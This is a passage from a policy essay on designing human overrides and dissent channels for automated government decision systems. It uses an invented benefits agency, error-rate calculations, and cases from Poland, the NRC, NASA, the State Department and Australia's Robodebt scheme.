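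The invented agency's system is right 95% of the time, so perfect caseworkers would agree with it in 95% of cases. That rate of agreement therefore does not prove that staff are rubber-stamping. But Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites European and British data protection guidance warning that a decision may count as solely automated if the human agrees too often.

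Now suppose its caseworkers have a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations that they challenge, of 3%. They override 2,000 of the 5,000 wrong recommendations and 2,850 of the 95,000 correct ones, for a total of 4,850 overrides and an agreement rate of 95.15%. Perfect caseworkers would have an agreement rate of 95%, so nobody could tell the two groups apart from the rate alone.

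Override rates also miss some disagreement. Polish caseworkers entered 16 of the 24 answers behind each profile, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that they sometimes chose answers to get the profile they wanted. That has the effect of an override but leaves no reason on file. Clerks evidently also had objections they did not express through overrides. AlgorithmWatch reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

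### When an override makes the decision worse

If the invented agency's overrides take effect directly, they correct 2,000 wrong decisions and make 2,850 correct ones wrong. The agency ends the year with 5,850 wrong decisions, compared with 5,000 if its caseworkers had accepted every recommendation. The caseworkers leave 97% of the correct recommendations alone, but they see 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so even a 3% false-alarm rate produces many mistakes.

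Overrides often go wrong in practice too. Green reviews experiments in which people struggled to tell good algorithmic predictions from bad ones and usually departed from the algorithm in the wrong cases. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also found a poor record of overrides among bail judges.

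The main evidence on the other side comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff often resisted scores distorted by a fault. Green acknowledges this result but cites other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework paper by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), likewise warns that human oversight can add its own errors and biases.

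A difference between the tasks may explain much of this conflict. The Allegheny staff could open the correct records and see that something was wrong, whereas a bail judge has to predict what a defendant will do, which no document in the file can show. If this explanation is right, overrides should work best when an employee can point to a fact that the system misread or never received, such as the arrears on the cleaner's payslip. They should work less well when the employee has only an impression, such as a caseworker's feeling that an applicant seems honest.

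Counting errors also gives them equal weight, but an agency may consider some worse than others. If every override turns a refusal into an award, a mistaken override results in a wrongful payment and a correct one reverses a wrongful refusal. Direct overrides would then be worth having if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.43 times as bad as a wrongful payment (2,850 divided by 2,000). Many people would accept that ratio for a cleaner who may lose her home, but the agency should decide on it openly because it affects nearly every later choice.

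### Who may override

According to the EDPS, effective oversight requires a person to have a means of intervening, enough information to judge the case, real authority to depart from the system and intentions that fit the job. Staff at Polish job centres could intervene, but the other conditions were often largely missing. Staff had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

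An agency can give the authority to override to everyone who handles cases or reserve it for a smaller group. Catalonia reserves it for about 100 validators among the 750 people who work with RisCanvi each day. A small group is easier to train, but its members may never have met the person concerned. At the invented agency, the caseworker reads the payslip, so she should at least be able to start an override. Her manager should not be able to withdraw that power.

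The rule can also depend on the direction of the override. American judges' overrides tended to put more people in jail. An agency worried that its caseworkers' overrides would similarly lead to more refusals could let a caseworker turn a refusal into an award immediately but require a check before she turns an award into a refusal. The agency would then make more payments to people who do not qualify.

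Giving staff the authority to override a recommendation does not guarantee that they will judge it independently. The European Commission's research centre ran field experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, according to the EDPS, and they generally put their company's interests ahead of fairness. So an agency that tells staff to use their judgement but makes clear that it wants fewer awards will probably get overrides that reduce awards.

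### What the caseworker sees, and when

A caseworker who sees the word "refuse" before opening the payslip may read the payslip as a reason to refuse. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience.

One remedy is to make people record their own view before they see the system's recommendation. Clinicians in some AI-assisted radiology workflows already do this, and Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved the combined performance of people and algorithms. Without that step, checking a prediction can be hard because, as Green explains, judging its quality is more difficult than making a prediction.

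But if all 50 caseworkers decide all 100,000 cases before looking at the screen, the agency loses most of the time it bought the system to save. Caseworkers may also stick to their first answers if a manager can see how often they change them, as Almog's freelancers did. Recording one decisive fact takes less time. Before the recommendation appears, the software could ask the caseworker for the applicant's usual monthly income. The cleaner normally earns 1,200 a month, but her March payslip shows 6,000 because it includes four months of arrears. The caseworker enters 1,200, the system has used 6,000, and the screen shows both figures, so the caseworker knows what to check without having worked out the whole case.

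The system could also withhold a recommendation when its figures conflict. The EDPS gives a very similar example of a welfare system that hands a case to a person when income records contradict the applicant's declared income. This works only for conflicts that the designers anticipated.

Explanations can lead people to accept wrong recommendations. In another experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Green cites further studies in which explanations increased trust in wrong recommendations, and one in which greater transparency made people worse at detecting and correcting a model's errors.

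In an experiment at Tapestry, an American fashion company, employees who decided how much stock to send to each shop overruled an algorithm they could understand more often than an opaque one, according to MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?*. They could inspect the understandable algorithm and try to fix its faults, and they tended to accept the opaque one partly because they knew that colleagues had developed and tested it. The experiment shows that people challenge a system more when they understand it, but an agency also needs those challenges to be sound, and the summary does not report whether the additional overrides were good ones.

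In the cleaner's case, showing the caseworker the income figure the system used, next to the payslip it came from, would probably help more than a paragraph about how the system weighs income. She can check the figure against the payslip, but she can judge the paragraph only by how convincing it seems.

### Who has to give reasons

Giving reasons takes time, and most designs require them from the person who disagrees. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the Polish software recorded each changed classification and required a typed justification. Clerks who accepted the computer's classification did not have to justify it. Some clerks also feared trouble from their supervisors if anyone later questioned an override, and the software's record could serve as a starting point for those questions.

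Dropping the requirement to give reasons for an override would make overrides easier, but nobody could then tell whether one was based on the arrears problem or on a hunch. If caseworkers also had to give reasons for accepting a recommendation, they would spend much of the added time simply recording that they agreed. At one extra minute for each of the invented agency's 95,150 acceptances, the total would be about 1,590 hours, close to a full year's work for one caseworker.

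It would be fairer if the software also asked caseworkers for their reasons in a random sample of the cases where they accept a recommendation, perhaps one in 20. That would cover about 4,760 acceptances a year, nearly the same as the number of overrides, so agreeing and disagreeing would bring roughly equal amounts of paperwork and scrutiny. The request should appear only after a caseworker has accepted the recommendation, because otherwise she would know which files to review more carefully.

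A useful reason for an override includes a fact, the document that proves it and the rule that makes it relevant: "The March payslip includes four months of arrears, and the rules count only regular income." Drop-down menus are quicker and make similar cases easier to count, but they offer only the reasons their designers thought of. Polish staff had to choose each person's main obstacle to finding work from 22 predefined options. If the menu doesn't include arrears, the cleaner's caseworker will have to choose "other", so the form needs a line of free text beside the menu.

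### A second reviewer

A second reviewer examines a disputed case before the override takes effect. Suppose the invented agency's reviewer upholds 90% of the correct overrides and 20% of the mistaken ones. The upheld overrides then correct 1,800 wrong decisions and reverse 570 right ones. The agency ends the year with 3,770 wrong decisions, compared with 5,000 if nobody overrode anything and 5,850 if every override took effect without review.

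The result depends heavily on the system's error rate. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, the same caseworkers override 400 wrong recommendations and 2,970 correct ones. The same reviewer then upholds 360 correct overrides and 594 mistaken ones, so the agency would make fewer errors without any overrides. The table adds a stricter reviewer, who upholds 60% of correct overrides and 4% of mistaken ones.

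| Wrong recommendations | Arrangement | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Direct override | 2,000 | 2,850 | −850 |
| 5% | First reviewer | 1,800 | 570 | 1,230 |
| 5% | Stricter reviewer | 1,200 | 114 | 1,086 |
| 1% | Direct override | 400 | 2,970 | −2,570 |
| 1% | First reviewer | 360 | 594 | −234 |
| 1% | Stricter reviewer | 240 | 119 | 121 |

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Let u be the share of correct overrides that the reviewer upholds, and w the share of mistaken ones. Overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions when

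e × d × u > (1 − e) × f × w

At the rates above, direct overrides help only if more than about 7% of recommendations are wrong. With the first reviewer, the break-even point falls to about 1.6%. Review has to become stricter as the system improves. If the system's error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer still upholds 90% of correct overrides, overrides help only if she upholds less than about 12% of the mistaken ones.

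The calculation holds the caseworkers' detection and false-alarm rates constant, though both may change. The EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, which would lower the detection rate and further weaken the case for overrides. But caseworkers who come to trust a better system may also raise fewer false alarms.

Applying one average error rate to every case is risky. A system that is wrong 1% of the time overall may be wrong every time an applicant has arrears. A reviewer who doubts overrides in general would then reject the ones most likely to be right. She should set her standard for accepting an override by the type of case, and relax it when a rule has just changed or several caseworkers give the same reason.

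#### Hiding which view is the machine's

The EDPS describes two ways of using a second person. In sequential review, the second person sees the first person's decision and confirms or challenges it, which suits cases where there is time for reflection. In parallel review, each person decides without knowing the other's decision, which prevents the first opinion from influencing the second.

The invented agency could combine them by giving its reviewer the documents and two proposed decisions, one from the caseworker and one from the system. The decisions would be labelled A and B in random order, each with reasons in the same format. The reviewer would not know which was the system's, so she could not protect herself by siding with it. If she chose the caseworker's, the override would take effect.

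Hiding which proposal came from the algorithm may not achieve much alone. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This suggests that people may defer to advice whoever gives it, so the reviewer should also not learn which proposal came first or which colleague wrote the human one.

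The second of these experiments, with 904 citizens, gives a reason to hide some details about the applicant too. Participants followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect had made them more alert. The cleaner's nationality does not affect whether arrears count as income, so a reviewer of that question does not need to see it.

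Blinding has practical limits. A reviewer who handles disputes every day will learn to recognise the system's phrasing, and may need to discuss a complicated override with the caseworker. The agency could let the reviewer record a provisional choice before that conversation. It should also avoid assigning the review to whoever writes the caseworker's appraisal.

A reviewer who rejects the override should sign the decision. Otherwise the refusal would appear under the name of the caseworker who had tried to stop it.

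Green lists written justification and supervisors' approval among the safeguards that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate. The reviewer's 90% and 20% are therefore assumptions, and an agency would have to measure its own rates before relying on the table.

### While the case waits

A hold during review affects people differently. It keeps the money coming if the agency has recommended cutting an existing benefit, and it stops collection if a debt is in dispute. But the cleaner has applied for something new, so suspending the refusal still leaves her with nothing. For a defendant awaiting a bail decision, a hold could mean staying in jail. A rule on holds must therefore specify what the person receives during the review.

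The agency could pay applicants provisionally whenever a caseworker overrides a refusal. If all 4,850 overrides concerned refusals and review took two weeks, provisional payment would spare 2,000 eligible people a total of 4,000 weeks without support. It would also pay 5,700 weeks of support to people who do not qualify. Recovering that money would leave those people with debts caused by the agency's own procedure, so the agency should probably write it off as a cost of review.

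A cheaper rule would pay provisionally only when a delay could cause lasting damage, such as an eviction. Another would let urgent overrides take effect immediately, with a review afterwards. Harm may already have happened by the time of the review, as the EDPS points out about checks on samples of past decisions, but this matters less when the early decision favours the applicant.

#### If nobody answers in time

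Every review deadline needs a default outcome for cases the reviewer doesn't decide in time. If the recommendation stands, the agency can reject dissent by doing nothing. If the override stands, unanswered overrides take effect without review, including mistaken ones.

Suppose that the first reviewer answers 80% of disputes on time and that the rest are a random selection.

| Default after a missed deadline | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain |
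|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation stands | 1,440 | 456 | 984 |
| The override stands | 1,840 | 1,026 | 814 |

By this count, letting the recommendation stand produces 170 more correct decisions a year. But it also gives managers who want fewer awards a reason to leave the reviewer's post vacant. Letting the override stand removes that reason and corrects 400 more wrong decisions, but it also makes 570 correct decisions wrong. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment should let overrides of refusals stand.

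Letting an override stand when the reviewer misses the deadline becomes riskier as the backlog grows. If the reviewer answers fewer than about 41% of disputes on time, this default leaves the agency with more wrong decisions than it would have with no overrides. The agency could send late cases to a named senior official before the default applies, but that official needs a deadline too. Whatever the default, the caseworker should receive the outcome and the reasons for it, even if the reason is that no one reviewed the case.

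### Green's objection

Green thinks governments rely far too much on overrides, however carefully designed. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He objects that people cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies legitimise faulty systems, because an official who doubts an algorithm can approve it anyway on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes.

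Green's clearest example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on whether judges could use COMPAS in sentencing. COMPAS is a tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, but it allowed the tool as long as judges used their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a judge has no reason to look at a score that may not change the sentence, and a score meant to improve sentences has to change some of them.

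Human oversight can also shift blame from the system to the people overseeing it. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, and the companies behind the technology blamed the officers for a poor investigation. The police chief did the same, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The EDPS uses Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the employee protects the system by taking the blame.

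A well-designed override addresses some of these problems. The invented agency's second reviewer turns a net loss of 850 decisions into a net gain of 1,230, so unreliable people can in principle improve on a fairly accurate system. Managers can test whether they do so in a particular office. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight somewhat. He wants agencies to show before launch that people can oversee the system, first in experiments with the public and then with their own staff. The reviewer's signature on a rejected override also makes it harder to blame the caseworker.

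Green's pessimism about people's abilities may also go too far for a benefits agency. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, which even an expert can do little to check, so it applies less to figures that a caseworker can check against a payslip. His remedies include public approval before an agency adopts an algorithm and monitoring afterwards. The monitors would need someone to notice that a figure is wrong, and caseworkers' overrides are one of the few sources of that information.

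An override procedure cannot repair a system whose purpose is the problem. Polish law called for help appropriate to each person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained ministry documents showing that officials had adjusted the scoring formula to place about 20% of unemployed people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. Officials later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and the ministry estimated that the change would affect more than 10% of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. A clerk who moved one person from the third profile to the second could not see the quota, and her override did not change it.

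Green adds that good oversight can make this problem worse, because critics find it harder to argue against a system that has a respectable check on its errors. He thinks governments should improve or abandon an algorithm that they trust only with frequent overrides, but the cleaner's caseworker has no power to do either.

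## Designing the route for challenging the system itself

The cleaner's caseworker has now seen three files with back pay on the payslip, and she suspects that the system always mistakes back pay for monthly income. She will see about eight such refusals this year, and her colleagues will see the other 392. To stop them all, she has to reach someone who can have the software changed. The agency has to decide whether that person only has to read her message (a reporting mechanism) or also has to find out whether she is right (a resolution mechanism).

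POGO found resolution mechanisms mostly at agencies whose staff disagree about technical matters, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA. This is probably because engineers can test whether a part is safe, but no panel of experts can settle whether the United States should recognise a foreign government. Objections to an automated system may be of either sort. Testing can show whether the system counts arrears as monthly income, but whether it may do so is a question of law. Testing also won't answer a political objection to the system's purpose, such as the Arkansas nurse's.

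### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In February 1971, the State Department gave its officers the right to submit dissenting statements but did not at first specify who should receive them, according to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*. It issued instructions that November. The head of an association of younger officers objected that nobody had to act on a dissent, and the association asked for an office with a duty to respond. In April 1972, the department officially opened the channel under the Secretary of State's policy planning staff, which still runs it.

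A diplomat using the State Department's Dissent Channel sends her message straight to the policy planning staff. No supervisor, not even an ambassador, can stop or alter it (The Foreign Service Journal, 2011). The staff have two working days to acknowledge the message and 30 to 60 working days to give a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"*.

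Few people use the channel. POGO reports an average of five to ten messages a year, apart from a surge in the late 1970s. Berndt and Holzer count an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977. Some former officials told POGO that staff at agencies with dissent channels may prefer less formal ways to disagree. Others described a fear of reprisal, and one former diplomat called the channel a "nuclear option".

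The channel's effect is disputed. Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holzer, who used to oversee the channel, argue that messages have prompted policy reviews and changed how leaders thought about the same problem years later, though neither is a neutral judge. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) wrote that "only a handful" of the hundreds of messages had affected policy. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who used the channel to challenge the embassy's political strategy in Iraq, told POGO that he could not recall a formal response. Long afterwards he heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

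The Dissent Channel has survived the upheavals of 2025 and 2026, at least on paper. The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a chapter of its staff manual dated April, still lists it as a way to object. The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026) counts 43 substantive changes to the manual's personnel rules since early 2025, which the department made without officially consulting the diplomats' association. None of the changes it describes concerns the channel. Staff have also used the channel recently. Ten officers won an award for a message opposing the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026), though the government still dismantled it.

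A reporting mechanism can still correct a faulty rule. In 2011 USAID opened its own channel, an email account in the deputy administrator's office, and in 2013 an officer named José Garzón used it to complain that the agency had few Hispanic staff. Donald Steinberg, then the deputy administrator, told POGO that the agency had been filtering out everyone without a master's degree to cut a huge pool of job applicants to a manageable size. He said that after the complaint, the agency found that the filter removed a disproportionate share of minority applicants, and it changed its hiring standards. Like the arrears error, this crude rule rejected people in bulk, and one email exposed it. Yet Garzón said that his dissent had "bounced like a dead cat". POGO does not explain why the two accounts differ, but a dissenter who never receives a record of what changed could easily reach Garzón's conclusion.

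### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels

The NRC, which regulates the American nuclear industry, has one process for objecting to draft positions and another for objecting to positions it has already adopted. From 2010 to 2018, staff used the first, called non-concurrence, about 15 times a year and the second, the differing professional opinion, about three times a year. POGO suggests that non-concurrence is more popular because it is simpler and deals with proposals. Someone who loses the argument over a draft can raise it again once the position is final. At a benefits agency, the equivalent of a draft is a new system or update that has not yet gone live. Staff could object at that stage, before it has led to any wrong refusals.

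The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the rules for challenging final positions. The dissenter describes the existing position, her own view, her proposed alternatives and what may happen if the commission does not adopt her position. She rates the need for prompt action, the safety significance and the complexity as high, medium or low. She also states whom she has talked to about the problem, or why she could not talk to anyone, and may name people she would like on the review panel. A programme manager screens the submission and may try to get her and the decision-maker to agree without a panel.

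If they don't agree, the NRC appoints a panel. POGO's 2020 report puts the panel at three or more members, but under the 2023 rules it normally has three and can have fewer. If the dissenter has supplied a list of names, one member comes from it. The chair cannot be her supervisor or her supervisor's supervisor, and panel members should have no authority over her. Wherever possible, the NRC also excludes people who helped form the position in dispute. The panel should ignore her qualifications and possible motives.

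Before investigating, the panel writes a short summary of the issues and sends it to her for comment and agreement. This makes it harder for the panel to replace her question with an easier one. It also narrows the inquiry, because the panel needs permission to add issues later, although it can report other findings in a separate memo.

The panel then examines records, interviews staff and writes a report. The 2023 rules allow 75 business days for this and 135 business days, or more than six months, for the whole process from submission to decision. According to POGO, most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120. In a 2018 survey, most dissenters were more concerned about whether the process was effective than about whether it was efficient.

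The panel's report does not bind the decision-maker, who normally heads the office that issued the disputed document. This is a weakness because the decision-maker may be defending their own office's work. NRC employees, but not contractors, can appeal to a more senior official. In 2019 the NRC rejected an employee's dissent about reactor fuel, then clarified its policies after the employee appealed.

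### Going ahead despite an objection

The Energy Department modelled its process partly on the NRC's but limited it to technical concerns about the environment, safety and health. The panel still only advises, but a decision-maker who wants to depart from its recommendations needs a senior department official's approval, according to POGO. Unlike the NRC, the department also lets contractors' employees appeal to its headquarters. At the benefits agency, that rule would help the supplier's engineer who was the first to know about the arrears problem.

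NASA first asks the two sides to write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on and each side's position, with its reasons, likely effects and recommendations. In urgent cases they can argue in person instead. In the arrears dispute, the caseworker and the software team would probably agree that the system used the March figure of 6,000. They might disagree only about whether the rules allow that figure, and a lawyer could answer that without investigating the software.

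At NASA, a contested decision usually waits while managers consider the dissent. A manager may go ahead anyway after acknowledging the risk and accepting responsibility for it. POGO observes that this exception keeps minor complaints from blocking an entire programme. A dissenter can appeal all the way to the head of NASA, which has happened at least twice.

NASA resolves disputes at the lowest level it can and keeps no central record of them. POGO points out that this makes it hard to tell whether problems recur. This would be a serious mistake for an automated decision system, because five managers might each settle an arrears complaint sensibly without learning that the other four had received the same one.

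### From one message to a finding

The invented agency can combine parts of these procedures. Its form should ask the caseworker what the system does, what she thinks it should do, whom it affects and which cases made her suspicious. She might write, "The system treats back pay as normal monthly income. I have seen three cases since February." The form should not require a case number or ask her to decide whether she is reporting a broken law, a bad method or a bad policy. A telephone clerk or an engineer at the supplier should be able to submit the same form.

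A named officer outside the unit that runs the system receives the forms and sorts them. Questions of fact and law go to a panel, which must answer them. Objections to the system's purpose go to the head of the agency, who must give a substantive written reply by a fixed date. Some dissents will need to go to both. For example, if the panel finds that counting arrears as income is lawful but leaves people who appear eligible without money for rent, it should report that, and the head of the agency should have to explain why the agency is keeping the rule.

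The panel needs a member who knows benefits law, a technical member who can search the system's records, and someone from the caseworker's list. Without the legal member, the panel might treat every dispute as a programming fault. The technical member, who should not have helped build or choose the system, keeps the panel from depending on the software team's account of its own mistakes. A summary of the issues could read: "Does the system count arrears as monthly income, do the rules permit this, and whom has it affected since launch?" Unlike the NRC's panel, this one should be free to add to the summary, so that nobody has to submit a second dissent if the panel finds the same error with holiday pay in the records.

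The caseworker has seen only three files, so the panel has to investigate the rest. For every case, it needs a log of the figures the system used, the software version, the recommendation, the caseworker's decision and the reason for any override. It also needs a copy of the system to test. The technical member could invent two applicants who each earn 1,200 a month and are identical except that one received four months' back pay in March. If the system accepts one and refuses the other, the panel will know within an afternoon that the back pay changed the result.

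Next, she could take 200 real refusals in which one month's income was far above the others, replace that figure with the applicant's usual income, and run the cases again. If 150 refusals turn into awards, somebody can read those files and count how many involve arrears, which would show how widespread the fault is.

Neither test requires the supplier to reveal its source code, so trade secrets are a weak reason to object. But the supplier has to provide the test copy and the logs, and the agency should write both into the contract before it buys the system. The agency should also keep old versions of the software. If the supplier updates it in April, a panel with only the new version cannot reproduce a refusal from March.

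### Stopping the system at once

A panel may need months, and Toyota's production lines are the usual example of a faster remedy. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes over to help. The line keeps moving at first, but if they cannot solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point, that part of the line stops.

The worker can pull the cord without proof or permission, and doing so is an ordinary part of the job. Federal dissent channels have a very different reputation. POGO reports that Troy Pruett, a director at the NRC, complained that senior executives had compared differing professional opinions to "nuclear bombs". Staff will seldom use a channel that their managers describe that way, and when they do, they will probably use it late.

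The agency could adopt a procedure modeled on the cord. When a caseworker reports a suspected fault, a specialist on duty would have two working days to review her examples and the logs. If he cannot explain the examples, a hold would begin automatically for that class of case. Here, the hold would cover applications in which one month's income is more than twice the usual amount.

The hold should suspend the system's recommendations while caseworkers keep deciding the affected applications by hand. Stopping the decisions too, as Toyota stops its production line, would hurt applicants like the cleaner, whose landlord may not wait. If 1,200 applications a year fall into the class, including all 400 with arrears, and each takes 30 minutes longer without the system, the hold adds 50 hours of work a month, about a third of one caseworker's time. Suspending the system for every case would add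 about 4,170 hours a month, the work of 30 more caseworkers.

An agency that can only switch its whole system on or off will almost never switch it off. Both the rules and the software have to let the agency suspend automated decisions for one class of cases, and a buyer should ask to see this feature working.

If the panel takes six months and the system keeps running, it would make another 200 arrears errors. If caseworkers catch 40% of them, they would miss 120. A six-month hold would take 300 hours of work, or two and a half hours for each wrongful refusal prevented, assuming that caseworkers decide these cases correctly by hand. Even if only one hold in five is justified and all five last six months, that comes to 12.5 hours for each wrongful refusal prevented. Many agencies would accept that to keep an eligible person housed, though they might not to prevent a smaller harm.

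Managers should be able to lift a hold under a version of NASA's rule, but the agency should require them to sign a statement such as "I accept that the system may wrongly refuse about 20 eligible people a month while the panel works." The statement should expire after a month, so that the manager has to sign again if the panel has not finished.

Staff who dislike the system could use holds to obstruct it. Limiting each hold to one class of cases, and letting the duty specialist explain the examples first, should contain most of that risk. Holds also work poorly for objections to the system's purpose. The Arkansas nurse objected to every reduced care budget, so a hold based on her objection would stop the whole programme. The head of the agency should answer her quickly, but the system would probably keep running in the meantime.

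### The decision, the appeal and the repair

The official responsible for the benefit rules, rather than the manager who runs the system, should decide on the panel's report. The official should answer each issue in the summary and give reasons. The agency can adopt the Energy Department's rule and require the chief executive to approve in writing any departure from the panel's recommendations.

The caseworker should be able to appeal if she disagrees with the original decision or if the decision-maker misses the deadline. When an NRC employee appeals, the original decision-maker has to give his views on the contested issues in writing, so the senior official starts with a written account of both sides. The NRC limits the appeal to the original issues, which keeps it short, but the benefits agency should make an exception if a new effect of the same fault has since appeared in the logs.

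After a decision in the caseworker's favour, someone still has to fix the system. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the decision-maker assigns follow-up tasks in a separate memo. The responsible office sets completion dates and must update the dissenter on progress. The NRC keeps closed files for 30 years and lists closed cases on an internal website. NASA's separate system for reporting safety hazards is stricter, keeping each case open until staff have completed every corrective action. POGO cites this as one reason ordinary cases there take nine to 18 months.

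The benefits agency should adopt NASA's rule, because correcting the software does not help people the system has already refused. If the fault had lasted two years, caseworkers who caught 40% of errors would have missed 480 of the 800. The case should stay open until the supplier has changed the software, the panel has repeated its tests on the new version, and staff have reviewed past refusals. The closing record might read: "Version 12 no longer counts arrears as monthly income. Staff reviewed 700 refusals and paid 480 people." The caseworker should get a copy.

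### When overrides add up to a warning

The route described so far depends on one caseworker deciding to submit a form. Colleagues who override the same mistake without reporting it also leave evidence, because the agency can count their overrides and look for groups of cases with more overrides than chance would explain.

Suppose the agency does not record arrears as a category but does record each applicant's trade. It has 400 applications a year from hotel workers. Across all cases, staff override 4.85% of recommendations, so it should expect 400 × 0.0485, or about 19 overrides, in this group. Chance alone will move the number up and down. The usual measure of that movement is the standard deviation. For n cases with an override rate of p, it is

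√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(400 × 0.0485 × 0.9515) ≈ 4.3

Hotel workers' cases have 38 overrides, which is 18.6 more than expected, or 4.3 standard deviations. If the true override rate in this group were 4.85% and the cases were independent, 38 or more overrides would happen about once in 13,000 times.

The excess overrides also give a rough estimate of how many recommendations were wrong. If staff override 40% of wrong recommendations and 3% of correct ones, 38 overrides out of 400 recommendations suggest that about 70 were wrong, compared with 20 at the system's average error rate.

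An agency that tests many groups will find some that look suspicious by chance. Suppose it tests 50 groups of 400 cases and accepts up to a 5% chance of a false alarm in each. It will probably get at least one false alarm. A simple fix, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups, which leaves 0.1% for each.

| Threshold | Overrides needed in a group of 400 | Chance of a false alarm in one group | Chance of at least one in 50 groups |
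|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 28 | 3.5% | 83% |
| Corrected for 50 groups | 35 | 0.07% | 3% |

The hotel workers' 38 overrides pass the corrected threshold of 35. But a group with 70 wrong recommendations would reach that threshold only about three times in four, and a group with 40, twice the usual number, only about one time in 20. So the system may still have a serious fault affecting a group that stays below the threshold.

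The test is also slow. After six months the agency might have 200 hotel workers' cases with 19 overrides, the same rate as before but still short of the corrected threshold of 21 for that many cases. The caseworker became suspicious at her third file and could have submitted her form months earlier. The agency should not make her wait until the overrides reach the threshold.

Overrides can also cluster for reasons unrelated to any fault in the system. If staff override refusals more often than awards, a group with many refusals will have a higher override rate than the average for all cases, so the agency should calculate the expected number from similar cases. One sceptical caseworker who handles most of the hotel workers' files could also produce the whole excess, so the agency should check how many people made the overrides and what reasons they gave. If ten caseworkers have typed "back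 pay", that is better evidence of a fault than the 4.3 standard deviations.

The agency would also learn from those typed reasons that it should start recording arrears. With all 400 arrears cases in one group and a detection rate of 40%, it would find 160 overrides where it expected 19, a difference obvious without a formula. In an office like the Polish job centres, where early figures showed clerks changing only about 1% of classifications, the test would be nearly useless, because 400 cases would produce about four overrides.

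When a group passes the threshold, the agency should open a system-level dissent automatically, so that no caseworker has to put her name to it. The duty specialist should carry out the two-day check, and the dissent should go to a panel if he cannot explain the pattern. The panel's technical member can draft the summary of issues from the reasons staff have already recorded.

### Where the Robodebt warnings stopped

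Many people warned the Australian government that Robodebt's income averaging was wrong or unlawful. In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traced what happened to those warnings. The design judgements in the last column of this table are not the commission's.

| Who warned | Where the warning stopped | What would have carried it further |
|---|---|---|
| Social services officials, in 2014 and January 2015, about the need for new legislation | A brief to the minister in February 2015 mentioned it, but the later cabinet proposal stated that the plan needed no legislation | A joint statement of both sides' positions, attached to the proposal |
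| Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, in early 2016 | Her supervisor and a help desk | A recipient with a duty to investigate, and a check of sample debts against payslips |
| Taylor again, a year later | The head of the department that ran the scheme | A panel from outside that department, with written reasons and an appeal |
| A tribunal member who ruled in several 2017 cases that averaging did not prove a debt | The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level | A rule that repeated losses open a system-level dissent |
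| An outside law firm, in 2018, in draft advice that averaging was unlawful | The social services department never had the advice finalised | A deadline, followed by an automatic hold |

The government could have had an answer much sooner than September 2019, when the solicitor-general's advice came. The NRC's 2023 rules allow 135 business days for a decision, 15 to lodge an appeal and 77 to decide the appeal, a total of 227 business days, or less than 11 months. On that timetable, a dissent lodged in January 2015 would have received a final answer before the end of the year, and Taylor would have had nothing to report in 2016. NRC cases have overrun the timetable, but by less than four years.

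A hold on the debt notices would also have been easier to justify than one at the benefits agency, because the government was collecting money rather than paying it. The hold would have postponed some savings. During the delay, a panel could have compared 100 averaged debts with people's actual payslips. Taylor had already written that her colleagues had to ignore such evidence.

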